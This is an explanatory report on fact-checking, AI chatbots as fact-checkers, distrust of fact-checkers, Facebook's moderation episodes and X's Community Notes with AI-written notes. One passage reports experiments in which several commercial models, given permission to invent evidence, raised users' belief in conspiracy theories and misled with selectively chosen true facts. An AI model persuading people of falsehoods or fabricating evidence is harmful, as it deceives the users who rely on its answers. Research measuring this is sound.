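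ChatGPT had correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but it recognised only 3 of the true ones, called 4 false and said it was unsure about 13. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when it said it was unsure. A model that is very good at detecting false headlines can therefore be nearly useless to readers if it cannot also confirm true ones.

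This experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, a now outdated model, without web search. Participants saw images of its answers and could not ask it questions. He and colleagues think their chatbots did better because of these differences and their use of more recent headlines. But in both experiments, people followed wrong verdicts.

Expressions of uncertainty had opposite effects in the two experiments. "Unsure" raised belief in false headlines in the older experiment, while "Unverifiable" lowered trust in them in the newer one. One possible explanation is that people judge an uncertain verdict against the verdicts they usually get. ChatGPT 3.5 called 22 of the 40 headlines false and only 3 true, so "Unsure" may have sounded fairly favourable. The chatbot in the newer experiment regularly confirmed true headlines, so "Unverifiable" may have sounded like a failed check. Neither experiment tested this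 explanation, and the results for true headlines in He and colleagues' two studies point in opposite directions. For now, developers cannot assume that answering "I don't know" leaves people's beliefs unchanged.

Renault and colleagues also tested fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The assistants' verdicts improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew which assistant had written the fact-check, their responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. A product's public reputation may therefore matter more than the slant that He and colleagues built into their unnamed chatbots.

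### Persuasion by conversation

A label contains a verdict and perhaps a link, while an assistant can also address a person's particular reasons for a belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds, which took an average of 8.4 minutes, while a control group discussed something unrelated.

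In the first of two main experiments, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control on a 100-point scale. Just over a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The effect had not faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment two months later, whereas the effects Hoes and colleagues measured had faded within a week. People who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview also changed their minds, but less.

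The result does not seem to depend on people seeing AI as especially objective. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, report that such conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are AI. Explanations also help without a conversation. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, people rated notes that explained what was wrong with a post as somewhat more trustworthy than expert flags with no explanation.

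Old conspiracy theories are easy cases in one respect, because people have spent years collecting evidence against them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test within days of both the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts did. The researchers found no reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats.

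After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on questions, advice about sources and reminders that missing information does not prove a plot. These conversations lowered belief in the conspiracy theories without raising trust in the official account, which hardly existed yet. That is encouraging for questions an assistant has no settled answer to. Two months later, people who had talked about the Trump shooting were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt, but conversations about Kirk had no significant effect on what people thought of a later attack on a church in Michigan.

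Suspicion of the assistant reduces its influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT discuss economic policy with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among participants who received no warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less, so most of the correction remained. They also wrote more and argued more. The warning's effect did not differ significantly between the parties.

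The same persuasive ability can spread falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue either for it or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and was about as persuasive. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy theory than when it argued against it, so a developer cannot treat user satisfaction as a sign of accuracy.

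Instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points, and the model remained about as good at arguing against the theories. The increase was smaller partly because the model refused to promote the theory in some conversations or ended up refuting it. Some of the effect remained because a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which checking an answer sentence by sentence would miss.

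The fourth experiment gave four of the most advanced commercial models at the time explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to increase it. A capable model can therefore behave this way, but its developer has to build that behaviour in.

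Sharing followed a different pattern from belief. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to publish it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised that share by less than 9 points with every model, and the increases were not statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe. That caution would slow the spread of a falsehood on a platform, but it offers less protection when a person asks an assistant a question and acts on the answer without telling anyone.

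### Errors at scale

Evidence from platforms shows that corrections work across party lines and that people accept them even from sources they distrust, though less readily. These findings largely carry over to assistants, but assistants are not necessarily better than every alternative. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that chatbots and ordinary web searches were equally effective at increasing people's knowledge of political topics such as immigration and climate change.

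People's readiness to accept corrections also makes errors dangerous. If an assistant answers 100 million factual questions and gets 95% of them right, it gives five million wrong answers, and the experiments suggest that many people will believe them. Raising its accuracy by one percentage point would prevent a million errors. For a fact-checking organization that publishes a thousand verdicts a year, the same improvement would prevent ten, though each of those might reach many readers.

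The errors do not necessarily cancel out, either. He and colleagues found that their chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when different people asked about the same headline. They supplied the headline automatically, so users had less room to slant the claim than in an ordinary chat. But if an assistant is that consistent and gets a popular rumour wrong, it will give the wrong verdict to nearly everyone who asks about it.

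People can recover from a wrong answer if somebody tells them it was wrong. In the first of the 2026 experiments, the model promoted a conspiracy theory, then corrected its false claims in a second conversation, and belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. Facebook could attach a fact-check to a post and notify the people who had shared it. To do anything similar, an assistant's developer would have to discover the mistake, find the private chats that contained it, and contact the people who had asked.

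## Why many people came to distrust fact-checkers

According to PolitiFact, when Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's US fact-checking programme in January 2025, he accused the fact-checkers of political bias and said they had "destroyed more trust than they have created", particularly in the United States. Indicator pointed out that he gave no evidence.

The charges of bias and damage to trust could each be true without the other. People may stop trusting a fair fact-checker because it keeps correcting politicians they like, and the side that a biased fact-checker favours may go on trusting it.

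The closest figures Meta has published are for Europe, in a company report to the European Union cited by *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, a commentary on Zuckerberg's decision. Meta demoted 13,876,973 items there because of fact-checkers' ratings and later reversed 1,849 of those demotions, about one in 7,500. No other category of demotion had a lower reversal rate. That is hard to reconcile with a programme full of errors, but many users never appeal, and the rate doesn't measure bias in the choice of what to check.

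### Trust by party

The best-known survey on the subject is Pew Research Center's *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor...* (2019). Later surveys on related questions include a 2020 Pew survey quoted by NewsBusters, a conservative media-watchdog site, and a 2023 survey described in MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*.

| Survey | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
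|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2019 | Fact-checkers tend to favour one side | 70% | 29% |
| Pew Research Center, 2019 | News organizations tend to favour one side | 89% | 57% |
| Pew, 2020, in NewsBusters | No confidence at all in social media companies to decide which posts to label | 50% | 11% |
| 2023 survey, in MIT Sloan | Platforms should try to reduce the spread of harmful misinformation | 65% | 93% |

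In 2019, both Republicans and Democrats thought better of fact-checkers than of news organizations, but the gap between the parties was wider for fact-checkers (41 points, compared with 32 for news organizations). Many Republicans also seem to want moderation but doubt the people who do it. In the 2023 survey, about 80% of all respondents supported warning labels from independent fact-checkers.

These answers can't show whether trust in fact-checkers fell, because each survey used a different question. The 2019 question had not been asked again by January 2025, according to *No more fact-checking for Meta*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The story credits the 2019 survey to the Poynter Institute.

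Many Republicans probably distrusted fact-checkers before Facebook gave the profession any power over their posts. Facebook began using fact-checkers' verdicts only in December 2016. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, told the AP that by 2012 fact-checkers were under attack, mainly from Republicans, some of whom looked up voting records to try to prove bias. Complaints about liberal journalists are much older. *Checking facts and fighting back* (Pingree, Watson and colleagues, 2018) traces them to conservative rhetoric of the Nixon era and describes a steep rise in the 1980s and 1990s.

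More recently, support for policing falsehoods has fallen in both parties. Axios' *America's fact fight fades* (2025) reports that Pew found less support than two years earlier, at a time of record-low trust in public schools and the news media. Bias against Republicans would not easily explain the decline among Democrats.

### What fact-checks do to trust

To test whether fact-checking causes distrust, researchers have to compare people who saw fact-checks with similar people who did not. Pingree and colleagues did this in June 2017. Over five days, 1,187 Americans read whatever they liked on a news site built for the experiment. The researchers added 23 real fact-checks to the site for some participants, and 12 real articles defending journalism for some.

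Fact-checks alone had no effect on trust in the mainstream media, but they raised trust among people whose version of the site also had the articles defending journalism. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded alike. However, participants with fact-checks on their site saw an average of fewer than four of the headlines and opened about one article for every two people. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a sudden backlash, but it can't rule out a slow loss of trust over years.

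Accusations of bias may damage trust in fact-checkers more than the fact-checks do. Pingree and colleagues cite several experiments in which politicians' attacks on the media strongly reduced trust in it. They also cite a study by Watts and colleagues, which followed news coverage over time and found that people saw more bias in the media after accusations of bias increased, but not after coverage became more favourable to one party. If the same is true of fact-checkers, Zuckerberg's statement was the kind of remark that lowers trust in them. *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) suggests that politically engaged Republicans may express distrust because they have been cued to do so.

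Two experiments nevertheless provide some direct evidence of backlash. Randy Stein and Caroline Meyersohn describe them in Nieman Lab's *Readers are more suspicious of journalists providing corrections than journalists providing confirmations* (2024). In the first, people read a detailed fact-check that either confirmed or corrected a claim about politics or economics, such as the false claim that congressional salaries had risen 231% in 30 years. About 10% of those who read a confirmation strongly distrusted it, compared with about 22% of those who read a correction. The second experiment used marketing claims, including one about time-saving cooking tips, and people were again more suspicious of the journalist who said a claim was false.

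Since this happened even with cooking tips, political bias can't be the whole explanation. Stein and Meyersohn think people see correcting others as disagreeable and demand more evidence for corrections. Professional fact-checkers are especially likely to get this reaction because they rarely publish a verdict of "true". Choosing claims that look false may make people trust them less, even when every verdict is right.

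The distrust is also milder when people judge particular fact-checks instead of fact-checkers in general. In the experiment reported in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Trump supporters gave the fact-checks they saw an average trustworthiness rating of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 among Biden supporters. Trump supporters found most of the fact-checks at least somewhat trustworthy.

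These experiments tested articles and labels, which are milder than removing a post or suspending an account. Zuckerberg spoke of fact-checking and censorship together, but Meta's fact-checkers could not remove anything, which users may not have known. *From moderation to chaos* (Cazzamatta, 2026) examined 2,053 debunking articles by 16 of Meta's partners in eight European and Latin American countries. Most of the false posts stayed online, with or without a label, but about 30% had disappeared, and it was unclear whether Facebook or the posters had deleted them. A user who saw a fact-check and then found the post gone could easily have blamed the fact-checker.

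### The Hunter Biden laptop story

Two decisions by the platforms became standard examples of fact-checking gone wrong. The first came three weeks before the 2020 US presidential election.

On 14 October 2020, the New York Post published a story about the foreign business dealings of Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate, Joe Biden. It drew on files from a laptop attributed to Hunter Biden and included pictures of a federal subpoena for the hard drive. For months the FBI had warned technology companies to expect Russia to steal and publish private files in a "hack-and-leak" operation, probably involving the Biden family and the Ukrainian energy company Burisma.

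The House Judiciary Committee's *Election Interference* (2024), a report by the committee's Republican staff, reproduces Facebook employees' messages from that morning. At 8:37 one wrote that the story was "pretty much exactly what we pregamed". At 9:06 another asked whether anyone could check with the FBI in Delaware. By 10:40 the company was demoting the story and contacting its fact-checkers, though it had "no updated info from FBI" and no fact-checker had given a verdict. It cut the story's distribution by 50% for a week.

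Twitter went further by removing links to the story, attaching safety warnings and stopping users from sending it in private messages. It lifted the ban the next day but kept the Post's account suspended until 30 October.

The laptop was real. According to the committee's report, the FBI had held it since late 2019 and had already authenticated it, but did not tell the companies. Federal prosecutors used its contents as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in June 2024. That August, Zuckerberg wrote to the committee that the reporting was not Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it.

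The messages are strong evidence of what Facebook's staff believed that morning, but they don't support everything the committee concludes from them. The committee writes that the FBI's actions unquestionably influenced the election, yet concedes that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Genuine files also don't prove every allegation that a newspaper bases on them.

The companies' main mistake was to rely on one authority. The FBI's warning gave them reason to ask where the files came from, but Facebook treated the story's resemblance to the warning as evidence. Even if the files had been hacked, the emails could have been genuine. The companies could have added a note saying that nobody outside the Post had yet confirmed the source of the files, which was accurate on 14 October, and updated it as they learned more. They restricted the story instead, and later had to reverse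 themselves in public.

### The ban on "man-made" Covid-19

On 8 February 2021, Facebook announced a longer list of false claims about Covid-19 and vaccines that it would remove. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (Rosen, 2020), a post by Facebook's head of integrity that the company kept updating, includes the claims that vaccines cause autism and that "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured". Facebook said it had consulted the World Health Organization and other leading health bodies. It could ban groups and accounts that repeatedly shared the listed claims.

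Decades of research had settled the question about autism, but nobody had established how the coronavirus first infected people. The rule also blurred the claim that the virus was man-made with the claim that it had escaped from a laboratory. A natural virus that researchers had collected could escape too, yet an internal Facebook email later described the company as having removed the "Wuhan lab leak theory".

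Facebook lifted the ban on 26 May, after three and a half months, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from public health experts. That day President Biden had ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origin, Fortune (2021) reported.

In July, according to emails reported by National Review, Facebook's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, asked colleagues why the company had been removing the claim "rather than demoting/labeling" it. The vice president for content policy replied that the company had been under pressure from the administration and others to do more, and added, "We shouldn't have done it." *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a second report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff, attributes the ban to White House pressure, while Facebook's announcement mentioned only health organizations.

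By 2023, the FBI and the US Energy Department had concluded that the pandemic probably began with a laboratory incident, but other agencies disagreed. Facebook's mistake was to treat this open question as settled when it banned a claim that may or may not be true. That would have been a mistake even if investigators had later proved that the virus came from an animal market.

Removal made the error worse. Facebook's February announcement said that fact-checkers could still review Covid-19 claims that weren't on the list, and that the company would label and demote any they rated false. Facebook could have used this milder procedure, which would have left the argument visible and required a fact-checker to explain the verdict.

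Facebook made both of these decisions itself. In October 2020 it acted before hearing from fact-checkers, and in February 2021 it wrote a rule that bypassed them. The episodes are therefore better evidence against hasty decisions by platforms than against fact-checkers, though Zuckerberg's statement blamed the fact-checkers.

Fact-checkers have also made mistakes. Steve Hayes, who runs the centre-right site The Dispatch, told the AP that those mistakes had justified some of conservatives' suspicion. Facebook's software also applied each verdict to many posts. In March 2020, according to Rosen, the company put warnings on about 40 million posts about Covid-19 based on roughly 4,000 fact-checking articles, an average of about 10,000 posts per article. One bad article could therefore give thousands of people a personal reason to distrust the whole system.

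### Unequal outcomes under an equal rule

Critics also point to how often fact-checkers correct each party. In the first nine months of 2024, PolitiFact criticized Republican officials for "mostly false" statements 88 times and Democrats 31 times, according to a count by NewsBusters' Tim Graham that the AP cited. Graham considered this proof that PolitiFact was not independent.

A neutral rule can produce the same kind of imbalance. Suppose a platform suspends anyone who shares ten or more false stories in a month. Two parties each have 1,000 users on the platform, and 50 users in the first party and 200 in the second reach the limit. The second party loses four times as many accounts, although the platform applied the same rule to every user.

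Now suppose that 200 users in each party reach the limit, but a biased moderator suspends all 200 in the second party and only 50 in the first. The suspension counts are the same as before, so telling a fair platform from a biased one requires measuring what the users did.

Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues compared Twitter's suspensions of Trump and Biden supporters in a 2024 paper in Nature, which MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes. They sampled 9,000 users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half supporting Trump and half supporting Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who posted the Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who posted the Biden hashtag.

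The researchers also looked at the links these users had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers had rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, including mainstream, highly partisan and fake ones. By those ratings, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. A neutral policy against low-quality news could therefore have produced a gap in suspensions about as large as the one observed on Twitter.

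The finding would be circular if fact-checkers lean left and mark down conservative sites for their politics, because the same bias would determine both which sites count as low-quality and who appears to share them. Mosleh and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with ratings from groups of ordinary people balanced between the parties. The Trump group had again shared about four times as many low-quality links. According to MIT Sloan's account of the work, the pattern held even with ratings from Republicans alone.

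This answers the charge that liberal raters created the difference. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't prove that Twitter was fair. People who shared poor sources were more likely to lose their accounts, but that doesn't explain why Twitter suspended any particular person. The raters also judged whole sites, and an unreliable site can publish a true story.

A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used 218,382 proposed Community Notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024 instead of ratings of sites. About 60% of these notes were on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes that raters with different views found helpful, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Republicans did not post more than Democrats overall.

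If Democratic volunteers had been targeting Republicans unfairly, the requirement for agreement should have reduced the imbalance, but the imbalance grew. Volunteers still chose which posts to write about, so the 2.3 figure doesn't measure how much misinformation each party shares. But together the two studies make it unlikely that biased fact-checkers explain most of the gap. They also mean Meta's switch to notes won't produce equal numbers of corrections for the two parties.

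Fact-checkers who treat both sides equally may still fail to earn trust. *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025) reports a survey of 1,010 American social media users about ten ways of dealing with misinformation, in which support for each depended partly on how fair it seemed. Someone who mostly sees friends and allies sanctioned can't easily tell how many people on the other side broke the same rule. Fact-checking could therefore have reduced trust among Republicans, as Zuckerberg said, even without the bias he blamed for it.

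### Whether people trust AI more

An AI assistant might avoid some of this distrust because it has no voting record for critics to look up and often tells people that a claim is true. If Stein and Meyersohn are right that constant correction makes journalists look disagreeable, an assistant that confirms some claims and corrects others should seem less hostile. But an assistant can also seem less hostile by agreeing with people when they are wrong.

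Research has not clearly established whether people consider AI less partisan than human fact-checkers. Before chatbots became common, AI had no evident advantage. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence on warning sources as mixed and cites a 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues. In that experiment, labels attributed to fact-checkers generally discouraged people from sharing false stories more than labels attributed to AI, the news media or the public did.

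Recent experiments are more favourable to AI, although they mostly measure whether people accept its verdicts. The chatbots that He and colleagues tested persuaded both liberals and conservatives, even though conservatives began with less trust in the true headlines that needed checking. But human fact-checkers' labels also work across party lines, so this result doesn't show that people think a chatbot is fairer.

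AI may also make other people's work seem less slanted. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that news became more acceptable across party lines after a language model rewrote it to remove bias. When the researchers then used language models to simulate the readers, the simulated ratings improved more than real people's on all four measures, including perceived bias and the trustworthiness of headlines. A developer who tests an assistant's apparent neutrality on simulated users would probably overestimate it.

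People already associate particular assistants with political sides. Renault and colleagues, as summarized by Wack and Warren, found that among users who asked for fact-checks on X, those who asked Grok leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. General trust in AI as a judge of facts may therefore matter little once people know which company made the assistant. Fact-checkers had a similar problem when Republicans came to see them as part of the liberal media.

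It is also uncertain whether people would keep trusting an assistant after it made mistakes that everyone could see. In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people followed ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, but nobody had told them which ones were wrong. The nearest test is by DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that warning people about ChatGPT's political slant made it less persuasive, but the warning accused it of bias and did not show people an error. A more direct experiment would show people an assistant's mistake and then test whether they believed its next answer.

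Platforms made their worst mistakes in public. Anyone could see that Twitter was blocking a newspaper's story, and Facebook announced when it started and ended its ban on the claim that Covid-19 was man-made. An AI assistant that treated the virus's origin as settled would make the same error in thousands of separate conversations, and its developer could later change the answer without announcing it. Users might trust the assistant for longer than they trusted Facebook, but only because they had no way to find out it had been wrong.

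## Notes that must win agreement across political camps

Community Notes relies on bridging instead of public trust in a fact-checker. Bridging means scoring content by approval from opposing camps rather than by total approval.

### How the algorithm scores a note

Raters mark each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. This produces an enormous table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Most of it is empty, because nobody rates more than a tiny fraction of the notes. The software then looks for a small set of numbers that would reproduce the ratings it has. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula for the rating that rater u is expected to give note n:

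rᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- rᵤₙ is the predicted rating.
- μ is the general mean, which reflects how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency, or how much more readily than average this person calls notes helpful.
- iₙ is the note's own score.
- fᵤ is the rater factor, a number that stands for the rater's viewpoint.
- fₙ is the note factor, which shows which viewpoint the note appeals to.

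The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note's own score is therefore the approval left over after the model accounts for lenient raters and for people who like the note because it suits their side.

The software finds whichever division among raters best explains their past ratings of notes, without being given their politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that on X this division closely follows political ideology, with negative factors on the left and positive ones on the right.

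According to X's public guide to the algorithm, a note usually needs a score of 0.40 to be displayed. A simplified example shows why a large number of approving ratings isn't enough to reach that score. Suppose two notes each get 100 ratings, 80 from left-leaning raters with a factor of −1 and 20 from right-leaning raters with a factor of +1. The general mean is 0.3, and all the raters are equally lenient.

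| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Total approval | 80% | 80% |
| Note factor, fₙ | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's own score, iₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

For the partisan note, the formula predicts a rating of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from the right, which matches the actual ratings. Another 800 "helpful" ratings from the left would raise the note's total approval to 98% but leave its score at 0.2, so a large camp can't get a note published through numbers alone.

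The real system also pulls every note's score towards zero, and only a good number of ratings can overcome that pull. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to be displayed, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system. A separate filter holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

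### What displayed notes achieve

In a survey experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues (2024), people trusted notes somewhat more than expert flags that came without an explanation. This result is better evidence for explanations than for bridging, and a professional fact-checker or an AI assistant can also give explanations.

Two studies measured how notes affect the spread of real posts. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached, as Miller and colleagues report. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced spread by 62% and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

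These figures cover only what happens after a note appears, when much of the post's spread may already be over. Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and a note appears after the first 800. Cutting the remaining 200 by 46% prevents 92 reposts, or about 9% of the total. One analysis cited by the Oversight Board found that notes on X appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post, while another put the average delay at 26 hours.

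Of 1.76 million notes written on X between January 2021 and March 2025, more than 90% never reached the public, according to an analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported by Fortune (2025). Meta said in September 2025 that it was publishing about 6% of notes.

Most of the notes still awaiting a verdict in June 2026 had failed for lack of attention rather than because raters disagreed. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of them had fewer than ten ratings. More raters, or better use of the existing ones, could rescue some of these notes.

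More raters would not help when one camp rejects an accurate note. In one study cited by the Board, X never showed users a note on 74% of the misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate one. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) argues that this gap on divisive subjects results from the system's design. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, came to a similar view after analysing more than a year of X's data.

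For example, during the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, a right-wing influencer posted screenshots of changing vote counts on the Associated Press website as evidence that officials were rigging the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and fact-checkers quickly wrote about it. People and AI programs proposed notes, but none passed the rating process, according to DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Fact-checkers handle this kind of claim well because vote totals are public.

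### An AI writer tested on live posts

X began accepting notes from AI programs in September 2025. Human raters still decide which ones to display, and X labels the notes as AI-written while people are rating them. This let researchers test a language model's corrections outside a laboratory, on many people from both camps.

Li and Bakker built such a program and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026 on posts that users had flagged. Grok searched the web and X for evidence. A second model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It wrote no note on 29.0% of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and none on another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

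The AI notes clearly appealed more to raters in the centre and on the left than to those on the right. Among centrists, they scored about 10 points higher than the human notes on a 100-point scale. The gain was almost as large on the left but only about 1 point on the right, and it shrank among raters with stronger views. On the study's fitted curve, the advantage disappears at a rater factor of about 0.55 on the right and about −1 on the left. Raters beyond those points would prefer the human notes, although the curve is least reliable at the extremes.

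Yet X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute much of this gap to timing. People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, but X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings, and the human notes received a median of 51, compared with 22 for the AI notes. X's scoring pulls notes with few ratings more strongly towards zero, which made it harder for the AI notes to score high enough to be displayed.

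To remove this handicap, the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. That difference was statistically significant, but there was no significant difference in how many notes would have passed the threshold. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note in 15.8% of cases and preferred the human note in 13.2%.

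Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They were more likely to praise the AI notes' sources than the human notes' sources, and less likely to call the AI notes argumentative or biased. Among raters who objected, 36.6% said an AI note wasn't needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the program had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. Similar shares called the AI and human notes incorrect (24.0% and 22.6%). So raters seem to have approved of the AI notes because of their tone and sourcing, with no sign that they thought the AI notes contained fewer errors.

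R Street Institute found the opposite pattern in display rates. It reported that between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of notes from all AI writers and 8.9% of human notes. The two results are compatible because R Street Institute compared AI and human notes on any post, including obscure posts that few raters see. Li and Bakker's comparison is the fairer test of the writing because it used notes on the same posts.

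### X becomes the main author

R Street Institute counted 93 notes written by AI programs in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all displayed notes, according to Indicator, which described the people behind such accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta reported that X itself ran the six dominant AI accounts.

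Miller and colleagues describe X's own program, the Community Writer, which runs under several accounts. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, while using only 22% of the ratings. By then, much of the timing problem that Li and Bakker met had disappeared. X now offers its AI writers some posts within minutes. When the Community Writer and somebody else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

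AI notes have mostly added to human ones. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a human, and 30% had none proposed by an AI program. Human writers were particularly useful on stories that moved fast or required knowledge of context.

Human raters catch some of the programs' mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review found AI notes with plain errors that raters had kept from being displayed, including one that called Donald Trump a "private citizen". But raters see only the notes that the software submits. In the largest pool of posts, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes for 11.7% of them. Other models had rejected the rest, partly by predicting how raters would vote. Another model deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only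 three ratings.

The community still has the final vote on X, but the company's models now write most of the notes that pass it.

### The Oversight Board's warnings

Meta asked its Oversight Board which countries to leave out when expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. In its March 2026 opinion, the board supported the idea of adding context instead of removing posts, but warned that notes could do harm in some places.

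The formula gives each rater a single factor, so the model can represent only one division in society. Suppose a country is split by both party and language, and the software learns the party split because it explains the most ratings. If both parties draw their supporters mainly from the majority language group, a note that slanders the minority could win approval from both, and the model would treat their shared prejudice as agreement between opponents. The board reports that South Asian organizations presented some evidence of this in India, where politics also divides people by religion, ethnicity and caste, but the board couldn't tell how common the problem was.

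The division that the software learns may not be political. A technical expert told the board that if a country's contributors rated notes according to whether they supported a soccer star, the algorithm would learn that split. Experts also said that a version with several factors is technically possible, but Meta gave the board no sign that it was building one.

Organized groups could also game the ratings. The board cites research on X's system that found bad raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted if they made up 5% to 20% of all raters. Meta leaves a published note's status open to change for two weeks, which gives a group time to vote it down. Meta told the board it had detected no such manipulation so far.

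The board advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, where a correction a day late may be useless and armed groups have reason to manipulate the ratings. It cited the 2024 riots in Britain after the Southport killings. Five prominent accounts that spread false information gained more than 430 million views, and only one of their 1,060 posts at the height of the riots received a note.

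Small languages present another difficulty, because notes need enough raters who can read them and who disagree with each other. Evidence from X suggested that notes in languages other than English were much less likely to be rated or published. Meta's system works in six languages, according to its user guide, *Community Notes*. They include Spanish but not Guaraní, which most people speak in Paraguay, one of Meta's test countries.

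Notes also depend on other people's reporting. Professional fact-checkers are among the most frequently cited sources in the notes that X displays, so a company that stops paying fact-checkers may weaken the notes meant to replace them. DiResta encountered this problem when building an AI note writer for US elections. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the program often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish what an election official had already said.

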